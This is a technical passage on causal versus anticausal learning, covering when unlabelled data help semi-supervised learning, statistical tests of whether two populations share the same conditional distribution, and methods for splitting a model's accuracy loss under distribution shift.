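Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled inputs. Extra inputs from the same population improve the estimate of P(X), but they improve the estimate of P(Y|X) only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X).

If X causes Y, the independence of mechanism and input means that unlabeled inputs can't help an analyst learn how Y depends on X. Suppose an analyst wants to learn the income limit for a benefit from a few households whose eligibility is known. Data on the incomes of a million more households, without their eligibility, would show how income is distributed but not where legislators set the limit.

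If Y causes X, the inputs alone can contain a lot of information about how to predict Y. In the earlier switch example, a large set of measurements with no record of the setting shows the two humps, and these determine the S-shaped curve that predicts the setting, except for which hump belongs to which setting. A few labelled measurements can settle that.

The usual assumptions behind semi-supervised learning tie P(X) to P(Y|X). Under the cluster assumption, inputs in the same cluster have the same label. Under the low-density assumption, the boundary between labels runs through a region with few inputs. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* adds the example of co-training, in which two classifiers use different sets of features and learn from each other's predictions. The theorem behind co-training assumes that the two sets are independent given the label, as one would expect if the label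 causes both.

*Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) proves a version of the claim for a noiseless case where the label is an increasing function of the input and the task is to fill in the function between known points. The function and the input distribution count as independent when certain vectors are at right angles. Unlabelled inputs help if and only if this condition fails, which Janzing and Schölkopf expect only in the anticausal direction. The result holds for both mean squared error and the surprise of a Bayesian predictor.

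For example, suppose the cause C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect is E = C². The share of effects below any value e is √e, because C² is below e exactly when C is below √e. The same function, √e, recovers the cause from the effect, so an analyst who assumes that the cause is evenly spread can learn this function from unlabelled effects alone. Unlabelled causes would not help to predict the effect, because they would look evenly spread whether the effect was C² or C³.

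The theorem doesn't cover noisy relations, and the broader claim has an exception. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge a predictor by its average error, which depends on P(X) as well as P(Y|X). Suppose the true relation is a curve and the analyst can fit only a straight line. The analyst can use unlabelled inputs to find where most cases lie and choose the line that fits best there. This lowers the average error, although the inputs give no information about the curve. So a small gain in a causal task would not refute the independence postulate, which makes the prediction harder to test.

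### The 2012 meta-analysis

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction by reanalysing results from three earlier studies. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the data sets into three groups:

- Causal: some inputs are causes of the label, and none is an effect of it or shares a hidden common cause with it.
- Anticausal or confounded: at least one input is an effect of the label or shares a hidden common cause with it. This group includes feedback.
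- Unclear: the documentation or the researchers' knowledge was insufficient.

In practice they relaxed the rule for the causal group and accepted a data set if they believed the dependence came mainly from the inputs causing the label.

The earliest comparison tested 11 semi-supervised methods against two ordinary classifiers on eight benchmark data sets, with 100 labelled cases each. Unlabelled inputs did not significantly improve accuracy on the only causal data set, but they helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones. Schölkopf and colleagues caution that the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the ordinary ones, so other differences between them could explain a gain. The semi-supervised methods also had access to the test inputs during training, which might help whether the task is causal or anticausal.

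The next comparison avoided both problems. It used six classifiers and 26 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Each classifier ran alone and then with self-training, in which it labels the unlabelled cases itself and retrains on the result. Self-training did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal data sets, but it reduced them on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.

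The last comparison covered 31 data sets with numerical labels. Before analysing the results, Schölkopf and colleagues classified seven of these as anticausal, nine as causal and 15 as unclear. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets, with a p-value of 0.0156. They usually helped little on the nine causal ones, where the p-value was 0.6523.

All three comparisons point the same way, but only 13 of the 65 data sets are causal. In the regression study, the p-value for the seven anticausal data sets, 0.0156, is the smallest that the two-sided test can give with that many data sets. The high p-value for the nine causal data sets means that the study did not detect a gain, but it does not show that there was none. Schölkopf and colleagues also did not report a test of the difference between the two groups, which is what the hypothesis is about. They describe their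 categories as subjective and the analysis as preliminary.

### Later tests

Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise with published results on language tasks. Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 percentage points across the 55 results they classified as causal, and by 1.70 points across the 50 they classified as anticausal. This time they tested the difference and got a p-value of 0.011.

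Although the average change for the causal tasks was almost zero, the standard deviation was 4.23 points, so some tasks gained several points and others lost several. The two groups also differ in their outputs. Typical causal tasks produce a structure or a text, such as a parse or a summary, while typical anticausal tasks produce a single category, and unlabelled data might simply be more useful for assigning categories. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others, and that published results may be a biased selection. One of their anticausal examples is predicting the sentiment of reviews, which several of the same researchers later described as a mixture of both directions.

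To control the causal direction, Jin and colleagues built an artificial task by pairing English sentences with versions in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They added random errors to one side of each pair and called that side the effect. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely an output matches the reference text.

| Data | Task | BLEU with labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data |
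|---|---|---|---|
| English causes cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English causes cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher causes English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher causes English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The gap is very large, but the design may explain much of it. In the anticausal task, the input has random errors and the target is clean. The semi-supervised method also trained the model to remove errors from text, which is close to what the anticausal task requires. In the causal task, the random errors are in the target, and the model can't learn to predict them.

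Jin and colleagues tested the postulate itself by compressing six sets of translated sentences in two ways. They encoded the original first and then the translation given the original, and then did the reverse. If the original and the process of translating it share no information, the causal order should give the shorter code. It did in five of the six sets, which is weak support because chance alone would produce at least five about 11% of the time. The exception was French to English, where encoding the English translation first gave the shorter code. Encoding English first also gave the shorter code when English was the original, so the result for this pair depended on the language rather than the direction of translation.

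Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the idea on data with both causes and effects among the inputs. They argue that, under the independence postulate, the useful information in the unlabelled data is how the effects depend on the causes, P(Xe|Xc). One of their methods learns one rule for predicting symptoms from risk factors in ill people and another for healthy people, then gives each unlabelled patient the label whose rule better predicts their symptoms. They tried it on two medical data sets, with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients in each of 100 runs.

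| Method | Accuracy, diabetes | Accuracy, heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression, labelled data only | 63% | 53% |
| Causal model, labelled data only | 67% | 55% |
| Causal model with unlabelled data (best version) | 70% | 52% |
| Separate rules for ill and healthy people, with unlabelled data | 66% | 72% |
| Standard semi-supervised method that ignores causal structure | 60% | 75% |

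The separate rules beat ordinary logistic regression on both data sets. But on heart disease, a standard method that didn't use the causal structure did slightly better than the separate rules, and on diabetes, the separate rules did no better than a causal model without unlabelled data. These results don't show that knowing the causal structure generally helps much.

In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to more complicated graphs. They fit a causal model to all the data and use it to generate extra labelled cases, but they say it is not fully understood why unlabelled data help.

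Castro and colleagues concluded that there is "very little hope" that unlabelled scans can fundamentally improve tumour outlining, because the task is causal. A failed prediction could count against the theory, but they offered no experiment and called for others to check. The prediction may be wrong even if the task is causal, because radiologists have learned to draw outlines where the brightness of a scan changes, which is usually where tissues meet. Unlabelled scans show where these changes occur, so they may carry information about where the outlines go. The annotators' mechanism is fitted to its usual inputs, which violates the independence postulate.

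This affects how to count the best-known successes of semi-supervised learning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that most are anticausal, and mention classifying handwritten digits and the topics of documents. But if annotators supplied the labels, the students in *Invariant Risk Minimization* would call both tasks causal, and the same successes would count against the prediction that unlabelled data helps only in anticausal tasks. One could reply that the annotators are reporting a fact that did cause the input, such as the digit the writer intended, and that the label is close enough to that fact to behave like it. That seems reasonable for clear digits. But a researcher who chooses between the two descriptions after seeing whether unlabelled data helped can fit the theory to any result.

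The original test is harder to repeat with large language models. Lyu and colleagues note that the earlier findings come from models trained from scratch on data that ran in one direction. Developers now train a model on large amounts of text before adapting it to a specific task, and this helps with parsing and summarising, which Jin and colleagues classify as causal. That is not clear evidence against the claim that extra inputs alone don't help with causal tasks, because the text also includes outputs, such as summaries that follow their articles.

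### From one population to two

Even if every experiment confirmed the semi-supervised prediction, that would not establish the fixed-conditional assumption. The experiments draw labelled and unlabelled cases from the same population and test whether P(X) carries information about P(Y|X) there, without changing either distribution. Unlabelled data can be useless in the causal direction even when the conditional varies between populations, as it does for the benefit whose income limit differs between states. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen nevertheless present the claim that unlabelled data are useless in the causal direction as the counterpart of the claim that the conditional is invariant only in that direction.

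Jin and colleagues also report results that involve two populations. They collected published studies in which researchers used a few labelled examples of a new kind of text to adapt a language model to it. Adaptation improved performance by an average of 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They had predicted this difference, reasoning that adaptation should work better when the mechanism stays the same.

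The opposite reading is at least as plausible. If the conditional were the same in both populations, a model trained on the source should already do fairly well on the target, and adding a few labelled target examples should help little. A large gain could mean that the conditional had changed and that the model learned the change from the new labels. Jin and colleagues also left out translation studies that dealt with words missing from the training data, because the mechanism might differ for such words. This is sensible for studying adaptation under a fixed mechanism, but it removes some of the cases that could have shown the mechanism changing.

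## Testing whether two populations share the same conditional

Unlabelled inputs from the target cannot show whether its conditional is the same as the source's. In the earlier disease example, positive tests rise from 18% of people in the source to 50% in the target. At least three different changes would produce exactly that rise:

| Change | Prevalence in the target | Share of positives who are ill | Share of negatives who are ill |
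|---|---|---|---|
| The disease becomes more common and the test stays the same | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| People enter the target population according to their test results | 25.6% | 50% | 1.2% |
| A new test kit gives false positives to 46% of healthy people instead of 10% | 10% | 18% | 2% |

Only selection by test result keeps P(Y|X) at its source values of 50% and 1.2%. Any other pair of values in the last two columns would also be consistent with P′(X), because P′(X) can be combined with any conditional to make a joint distribution. A million more test results without diagnoses would measure P′(X) more precisely, but would not help distinguish between the three explanations.

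A few diagnoses can show whether the probability of illness given a positive test has changed. Suppose doctors diagnose 20 randomly chosen people who tested positive in the target population, and 18 are ill. If the true share were still one half, the probability of finding 18 or more ill would be 211/1,048,576, or about 0.0002. If the disease has become more common and the test is unchanged, the expected number is 18.

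This calculation treats the source's rate of one half as known. If that rate were estimated from only 20 source patients, 10 of them ill, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance with probability 0.007 (by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions). Testing the fixed-conditional assumption therefore requires labels from both populations, and the result depends on how many come from each.

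### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that P(Y|X = x) = P′(Y|X = x) for all inputs x in the overlap, except possibly a set of inputs with probability zero. A false alarm is a rejection of a true null, and analysts usually aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A test's power is its probability of rejecting the null when it is false.

An ordinary two-sample test checks whether the joint distributions are equal, P(X,Y) = P′(X,Y), not just the conditionals. In the earlier clinic that admits patients by their test results, 69% of patients test positive, compared with 18% of the general population. With enough records, an ordinary test would reject equality even though the conditional is the same in both. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, point out that such tests therefore generally don't apply here. Most earlier work compared only conditional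 averages, which would miss a change in how widely labels vary around the average.

When the input is a yes-or-no test result, the analyst can compare the two populations' labels among the positives and then among the negatives. When the input is continuous, no two records share the same value, so the comparison requires an assumption about how the conditional behaves between values.

### Why no test works for all distributions

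Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every pair of continuous distributions that satisfy the null, its power is at most 5% against every pair that doesn't, whatever the sample size. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time would do as well.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients have an infection, whatever their temperature. The null is false. Now divide the temperature scale into a trillion narrow cells and mark each one "infected" or "healthy" by tossing a coin. Suppose that in both populations a patient is infected exactly when their temperature falls in an "infected" cell. Source patients are spread evenly over all the cells, but 90% of target patients are in "infected" cells. The conditional is the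 same in both populations, so the null is true.

With a few thousand patients, hardly any two will share a cell, so nobody can learn the marks from the data. The records will look just like those from the first case. A test that usually rejects in the first case must therefore also usually reject for at least some arrangements of the marks, even though the null is true for all of them.

Shah and Peters proved a similar result for tests of conditional independence in 2020. Lee and colleagues could not reuse it directly because it assumes that the number of records from each group is random, whereas here the two sample sizes are fixed.

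An analyst can test whether two populations have the same input distribution by shuffling the "source" and "target" markers among the records. If the input distributions are the same, shuffling does not change the distribution of either sample, so the analyst can see how large a difference arises by chance. Shuffling does not work for testing whether the conditionals are the same, because the input distributions may differ even when they are.

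Testing becomes possible if we assume, for example, that infection doesn't depend on the twelfth decimal place of a temperature. That is reasonable, but it is still an assumption, and every test below makes a similar one. Some require an accurate estimate of how the inputs differ between the populations, and others require nearby inputs to have similar conditionals. A rejection means either that the conditionals differ or that the test's assumption failed.

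### Testing independence from the domain variable

The null hypothesis is that Y is independent of the domain variable D given X. Boeken and Mooij pointed out in 2021 that conditional independence tests can therefore compare two populations. Yan and Zhang doubted that this makes sense in general, because these tests treat D as random, while the analyst fixes how many records have each value of D.

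Lee and colleagues solve the problem by discarding a few records. They draw the number of source records from the binomial distribution that would apply if each record's population were random, and take the rest from the target. They set the total slightly below the number of records available so that neither population is likely to run out. If one does, the procedure accepts the null. With their setting and 1,000 records from each population, it discards about 5% of the data. They prove that the converted test keeps the original's false-alarm rate and power as the samples grow.

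One such test is the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters introduced. Code D as 0 for the source and 1 for the target. The analyst pools the data and fits two regressions, one that predicts the label from the input, f(x), and one that predicts the population from the input, g(x). For each record, the analyst multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)] × [dᵢ − g(xᵢ)]

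The test statistic is √n times the average of these products, divided by their standard deviation. If the null is true and the regressions are accurate, the products average zero and the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples.

In the disease example, suppose the analyst pools equal numbers of people from the two populations. Among those who test positive, 79% are ill and 74% come from the target. The product of the two errors is positive for an ill person from the target, whose errors are both positive, and for a healthy person from the source, whose errors are both negative. It is negative for the other two combinations. Among people who test positive, the product averages 0.08, which is above zero because illness is more common in those from the target than in those from the source.

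This test can detect only differences in the average label that do not cancel out. If risk rose by 10 percentage points among the young and fell by 10 among an equal number of old people, the products could average zero. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the test did well when the label's average shifted by a constant but lost power when mainly its variability changed.

### Ranking target records among source records

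Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, compare whole conditional distributions. Their test gives each record a score:

s(x,y) = P(y|x) / P′(y|x)

A low score means that the label is more typical of the target than of the source for that input. The steps are as follows:

1. Use part of the data to estimate the score and the ratio of the input distributions, P′(x)/P(x).
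2. Match each of K remaining target records with its own batch of m source records.
3. Weight the records in each batch, including the target record, in proportion to P′(x)/P(x).
4. Find the share of the weight that belongs to source records with lower scores than the target record, breaking ties at random. Call this share U.

If the null is true, weighting makes the target record equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages one half. If the null is false and the score is accurate, U averages less than one half. The test statistic is

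T = √(12K) × (½ − average of U),

and the test rejects at the 5% level when T exceeds 1.64. The 12 appears because a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12. In the disease example, with exact ratios and large batches, U averages 0.33. Ranking 20 target records would then typically give a T of about 2.6.

The false-alarm rate depends on the estimated ratio of the input distributions but not on the score, so a bad score only reduces the test's power. Since the ratio involves no labels, analysts can estimate it from unlabelled target inputs and save their few labelled ones for the score. Unlabelled data therefore help test the assumption, even though they can't test it alone.

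Both ratios come from classifiers trained to tell source records from target records, one using only the inputs and the other using the inputs and labels. If the two samples are the same size and a classifier gives a record an 80% chance of coming from the target, such records are four times as common in the target as in the source. The score is one ratio divided by the other.

How well the test works depends heavily on the classifier. Hu and Lei simulated a label that depended linearly on five inputs, with noise of standard deviation 1. To make the null false, they raised the label by 0.5 in the target. They used batches of 50 source records and ran each setting 1,000 times. The table shows how often the test rejected the null.

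| Labelled target records | False alarms, logistic regression | Power, logistic regression | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4% | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| 500 | 6.5% | 97.8% | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 100% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 100% | 100% |

Logistic regression was the right model for these data. Random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, estimated the input ratio poorly. More data raised the false-alarm rate, because ranking more records made the test more sensitive to the error in the ratio. When Hu and Lei gave the test the true input ratio and kept the random forest's score, the false-alarm rate stayed between 4% and 6%.

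Large batches also need a lot of source data. With 1,000 target records, the test ranked 145, used the rest for estimation, and required 8,105 source records.

Hu and Lei suggest checking the input ratio by how well the classifier used to estimate it separates source from target on new data. This check can mislead because, if the inputs have the same distribution in both populations, the correct ratio is 1 everywhere and even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time. Testing whether the classifier's probabilities are calibrated would be more direct, since the weights come from those probabilities.

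### A correction for errors in the input ratio

Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, make the ranking test less sensitive to errors in the input ratio. They compare source records (x,y) with target records (x′,y′) in pairs. Write γ(x) for P′(x)/P(x), and let a be 1 if the source record has the lower score and 0 otherwise. The original test is based on the average of γ(x)a, which is one half under the null. The corrected version averages

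γ(x)a + α(x′) − γ(x)α(x),

where α(x) is the probability that a source record with input x has a lower score than a randomly chosen target record. The two added terms cancel on average when γ is correct, so they do not change the expected value. When γ is wrong, they offset most of the error. The bias that remains is the average, over source inputs, of the error in γ multiplied by the error in α. If either estimate is exact, the bias is zero. If both are slightly wrong, the product of the errors is much smaller than either one.

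The analyst now also has to estimate α, which takes another regression. In return, both estimates can converge more slowly than the original test requires. The product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the total number of records. This holds, for example, if each error shrinks faster than n to the power −¼.

In simulations with 500 inputs, the correction reduced the false alarm rate from 61% to 15% when there were 250 records for the test and 500 more for learning the score. With 2,000 records for the test and 4,000 for learning the score, it reduced the rate from 25% to 7.6%. The nominal rate was 5%, so in the smaller samples the corrected test still gave three times as many false alarms as it should have. With only five inputs, both versions kept false alarms low, and the correction raised power from 32% to 64% at the smaller sample size.

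Both papers also use 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Hu and Lei split the data mainly by air speed, then removed speed from the inputs. Their median p-values were 0.003 or less with logistic regression and between 0.29 and 0.50 with a neural network. They trusted the neural network more because it separated the two groups more accurately. Chen and Lei used a similar split, and their corrected test gave a p-value of 0 with linear methods and 1 with a combination of flexible methods. They count the non-rejection as correct because they split the data by an input.

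That reasoning holds only if speed is still one of the inputs. Once speed is removed, it becomes an unrecorded variable that differs between the groups. If speed affects the noise among wing sections with the same remaining inputs, the conditional differs between the groups, and the neural network's high p-values in Hu and Lei's experiment are failures to detect that difference. We therefore cannot tell from this real data set which of their two results was right.

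### Distances between conditionals

Another approach is to apply the covariate-shift weights to one sample and then compare the joint distributions. If the two populations share the same conditional, the weighted joint distributions are equal, so an ordinary two-sample comparison is valid apart from errors in the weights.

Lee and colleagues test whether two populations share the same conditional by using a classifier to distinguish the two samples from inputs and labels together. If the conditionals are the same, the classifier's weighted accuracy is 50%. In the disease example, the best possible classifier would distinguish the reweighted source from the target correctly 62% of the time. The test needs an accurate input ratio to avoid false positives and a good classifier to detect real differences.

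They also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity of pairs within one sample, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the two. For suitable kernels, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The weights again come from the input ratio, but the theory allows larger errors in that ratio than the theory for Hu and Lei's test does.

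Yan and Zhang avoid the input ratio altogether. Their conditional energy distance compares the labels in the two populations at one input x. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be source labels and Y₁′ and Y₂′ target labels, all drawn independently at that input. The squared distance is

2E|Y₁ − Y₁′| − E|Y₁ − Y₂| − E|Y₁′ − Y₂′|.

The local distance at x measures how much the two conditional distributions differ there, and it is zero only if they are the same. For a yes-or-no label, it is twice the squared difference between the two populations' probabilities of "yes" at x. In the disease example, this is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.32 for a positive test and 0.015 for a negative one.

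The global test averages the squared distance over all inputs, weighted by [P(x)P′(x)]². This weight is largest for inputs that are common in both populations, so a large change at a rare input may contribute little to the total. In the disease example, negative test results contribute as much as positive ones, although their squared distance is about 20 times smaller.

With continuous inputs, the analyst must estimate each conditional from records with similar inputs. The results depend on how close a record's inputs must be to count as similar. Yan and Zhang show that with four or more inputs, this smoothing causes a bias that does not become negligible even in large samples.

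The test computes p-values with a local bootstrap. For every record, it draws a new label from pooled source and target records with similar inputs, which makes the null approximately true, and then recomputes the statistic. After many repetitions, the p-value is the fraction of recomputed statistics at least as large as the original. The method needs no density ratios and uses all the data for the test, but it is slow. Direct computation takes a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of the sample size, so doubling the data multiplies the work by 16.

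### How the tests compare

Lee and colleagues ran 12 tests on simulated data with ten inputs. The table shows results for some of these tests with 2,000 records, when the label's average either stayed the same or rose by 0.5 in the target. In the easier version, all inputs lay in a narrow range, which limited the input ratio. In the harder version, the inputs had no limits, and the averages of four inputs differed by one standard deviation between the two populations.

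| Test | Easier: false alarms | Easier: power | Harder: false alarms | Harder: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products of prediction errors | 6.0% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 70.2% |
| Ranking test | 6.2% | 99.6% | 3.0% | 68.8% |
| Corrected ranking test | 4.4% | 99.4% | 6.0% | 67.4% |
| Weighted classifier | 6.4% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted kernel, all pairs | 6.2% | 100% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Conditional energy distance (later version) | 6.0% | 98.8% | 5.8% | 52.0% |

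The weighted classifier and kernel tests could barely detect anything in the harder version. A standard measure of the information left after weighting is the number of records divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, so 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. The ranking tests also use weights but lost much less power.

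The tests' relative performance depended on the kind of shift. When the labels were very noisy and their variability changed, the weighted classifier and kernel tests did better than the ranking tests, because the ranking tests also have to estimate the ratio of the conditionals. One conditional-independence test almost never rejected a false null in the setting shown in the table but did well on the noisy labels. Another rejected a true null about 15% of the time when there were only 200 records.

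Lee and colleagues also ran the tests on real superconductor data with 81 input variables and artificial shifts. When they estimated the input ratio with logistic regression, several weighted tests, particularly those based on classifiers, gave too many false alarms. A more flexible estimate reduced the false alarms considerably. In one respect, these experiments were easier than most real problems. Under the null, Lee and colleagues drew the labels independently of the inputs, so the conditional was the same at every input.

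No single test is best when the analyst does not know what kind of change to expect. Running several tests and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate. A better approach is to simulate data that resemble the real inputs, with the same conditional in both populations, and check which tests keep their nominal false-alarm rate before looking at the real labels.

### Using unlabelled inputs under a stated assumption

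Unlabelled inputs provide direct evidence about the labels if the analyst assumes that one part of the joint distribution is fixed. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, base tests on two such assumptions. The first is that P(X|Y) is fixed, so any change in P(X) must come from a change in P(Y). The second is that P(X) is fixed, so any change in the joint distribution must come from a change in P(Y|X).

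Under the first assumption, the rise in positive tests from 18% to 50% is strong evidence that the disease has become more common. When the two labels overlap in their inputs, this change in prevalence also changes P(Y|X). But if the rise came from a new test kit that gives more false positives, we would wrongly conclude from the same statistical test that prevalence had changed. The second assumption doesn't help in the disease example, because the inputs clearly changed.

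Tenzer and colleagues' test compares new data with a known reference distribution and works in rounds:

1. Collect a small batch of labelled records and a batch of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a predictor on the labelled records and predict the missing labels.
3. Do the same with many artificial batches drawn from the reference distribution.
4. Divide a positive summary of the real predictions by the average of that summary over all the batches, real and artificial.

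Under the null, this ratio averages 1. The analyst multiplies the ratios from successive rounds, and if the null is true, the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check the product after every round, then stop and reject the null as soon as it passes 20, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor.

Adding this test to a combination of existing tests increased power in simulations where the share of positive labels rose from 50% to 52%, especially when the input and the label were only weakly correlated. Each round had 15 labelled records and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones. The proofs that the test has power cover only binary inputs and labels.

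The reference distribution is usually unknown too. If the analyst estimates it, the false-alarm rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all the data so far. This distance is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. It can grow with every round, so an estimate that is accurate enough for ten rounds may not be for 500.

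Tenzer and colleagues also apply the test to private health insurance in California in 2017 and 2019, after concluding from their own analysis that P(X|Y) had stayed fixed. That analysis requires labels from both years, so for a new population with no labels, an analyst would have to justify the assumption using knowledge of how the data arose.

### Interpreting the result

A test can compare the two conditionals only on inputs that occur in both populations. If the source contains people aged 20 to 60 and the target people aged 40 to 90, the overlap is 40 to 60, and accepting the null there gives no evidence about a predictor's accuracy for 80-year-olds. Even within the overlap, estimates can be unstable where inputs are much more frequent in one population than in the other. Hu and Lei removed simulated records whose density ratios were above 100 or below 1/100, and Chen and Lei used limits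 of 50 and 1/50. Such trimming makes the estimates more stable but narrows the range of inputs that the result describes.

Failing to reject does not confirm that the conditional is fixed. Suppose the share of positives who are ill is 50% in the source and has risen to 70% in the target. With 20 labelled positives from the target, a one-sided 5% test rejects only if at least 15 are ill, so it would miss this change 58% of the time. Hu and Lei say only that methods based on covariate shift "may be plausible" after a non-rejection. Chen and Lei say that the analyst can then use models trained on the source "safely", which is too strong when the labelled sample is small.

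A confidence interval shows how much remains uncertain. If 10 of the 20 people are ill, the estimate equals the source's rate of 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 27% to 73%. An analyst who wants evidence that the rate is close to 50% should first decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval excludes larger differences. To rule out differences of more than five percentage points with a 90% interval, the analyst would need about 270 labelled positives, even if exactly half of them were ill.

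With very large samples, by contrast, a test can detect differences too small to affect decisions. With 100,000 labelled positives, it would almost certainly detect a rise in risk from 50% to 51%. If doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 20%, this change would not alter any decision about these patients. Rejection shows that a difference exists, but the analyst still has to estimate its size, find which inputs it affects and work out how much it reduces performance. Methods that split a performance loss into parts address the last of these tasks directly.

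Rejection also doesn't explain why the conditional differs. The cause may be how doctors or analysts collected the target labels. If doctors order the definitive diagnosis only for people who also have symptoms, 18 of 20 labelled people who test positive may be ill, even though the rate among everyone who tests positive is still one half. Randomly selecting people to diagnose within each test result avoids this problem.

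The tests are most reliable when the target has many labels, but an analyst with that many labels could also use them to retrain the predictor or measure its error directly. With few labels, the tests can detect large changes, such as the jump from 50% to 90%, but will often miss moderate ones. Labels from several source populations can help, because the analyst can then use the same comparisons to look for inputs whose conditional has stayed fixed across all those populations.

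## How often inputs and conditional change together in census, traffic and replication data

A test can show that two conditionals differ without showing whether the difference matters to people who use a predictor. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split a predictor's loss of accuracy into parts due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the conditional. Researchers have since applied their method to thousands of pairs of populations, mostly pairs of US states.

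### Splitting a loss of performance

Let L(x) be the predictor's average error on source cases with input x, and L′(x) its average error on target cases with the same input. The predictor gives the same answer in both populations, so if the conditional is fixed, L(x) and L′(x) are equal wherever both exist. To compare them fairly, Cai and colleagues average both over the same inputs. They use a shared distribution,

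S(x) ∝ P(x)P′(x) / [P(x) + P′(x)],

which is large where an input is common in both populations and zero where it is missing from either. The rise in average error from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

- Inputs, from source to shared: the average of L over S, minus its average over P.
- Conditional: the average of L′ − L over S.
- Inputs, from shared to target: the average of L′ over P′, minus its average over S.

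Suppose a model predicts whether people have a job, and the source population is much younger than the target population.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 25 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

The average error rises 28 points, from 14% in the source to 42% in the target. Switching from the source's age mix to the shared one, while keeping the source's error rates, raises the error from 14% to 20%. Switching to the target's error rates then raises it to 30%, and switching to the target's age mix raises it to 42%. Under this split, the change in the conditional accounts for 10 of the 28 points, or 36%, and the change in the inputs accounts for the other 18.

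Nobody can draw records from the shared distribution, so Cai and colleagues reweight the records they have. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, each record's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the other sample. In the example, the source weights are 0.2 for people under 25 and 0.8 for older people. The covariate-shift weights, P′(X)/P(X), would be 0.25 and 4. Those ratios can grow without limit, so the split is more stable with weights based on probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The split needs target labels, but only enough to evaluate the predictor, not to train a new one.

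Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had built. In one, they trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data but left education out of the inputs. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to the conditional, as it should when a cause missing from the inputs is distributed differently in the two states. Retraining on West Virginia data alone, with education included, raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

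In another example, a model was trained on people aged 25 or under and applied to people of all ages. The split attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the step from the shared distribution to the target, which suggested that the model needed data on older people. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the source included a few older people, the step from the source to the shared distribution was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

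### Limits of the split

If the conditional term is not zero, the conditional has changed, unless the difference is due to sampling error. But a term of zero does not show that the conditional is fixed, because the split covers only one predictor and one measure of error. Suppose a model answers "no" for everyone in two groups of equal size. If the share of people whose true label is "yes" falls from 40% to 10% in one group and rises from 10% to 40% in the other, the conditional has changed in both groups, but the average error is still 25%.

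The size of the conditional term also depends on which inputs we average over. In the employment example, only the error rate for older people changed, by 20 points. That change averages 4 points over the source's age mix, 10 over the shared mix and 16 over the target's, so the conditional accounts for 14%, 36% or 57% of the same loss. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on which of several shared distributions they used, but all of these give more weight to inputs that are common in both populations.

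The comparison also covers only inputs that occur in both the source and the target. An input that never occurs in the source has no L(x) to compare with L′(x), so errors on it count toward the change in inputs, even if its labels follow a new rule.

An average can hide a large loss in a small group. A two-point fall in a hospital model's accuracy might mean two points for every kind of patient, or 20 points for a tenth of them and none for the rest. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed a method called SHIFT to find such groups. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss that matter. SHIFT tests whether any group of at least that size has lost more than that amount because its inputs changed, and separately because the conditional changed. It averages the conditional's effect over target inputs, so in the employment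 example it would use the 16-point figure.

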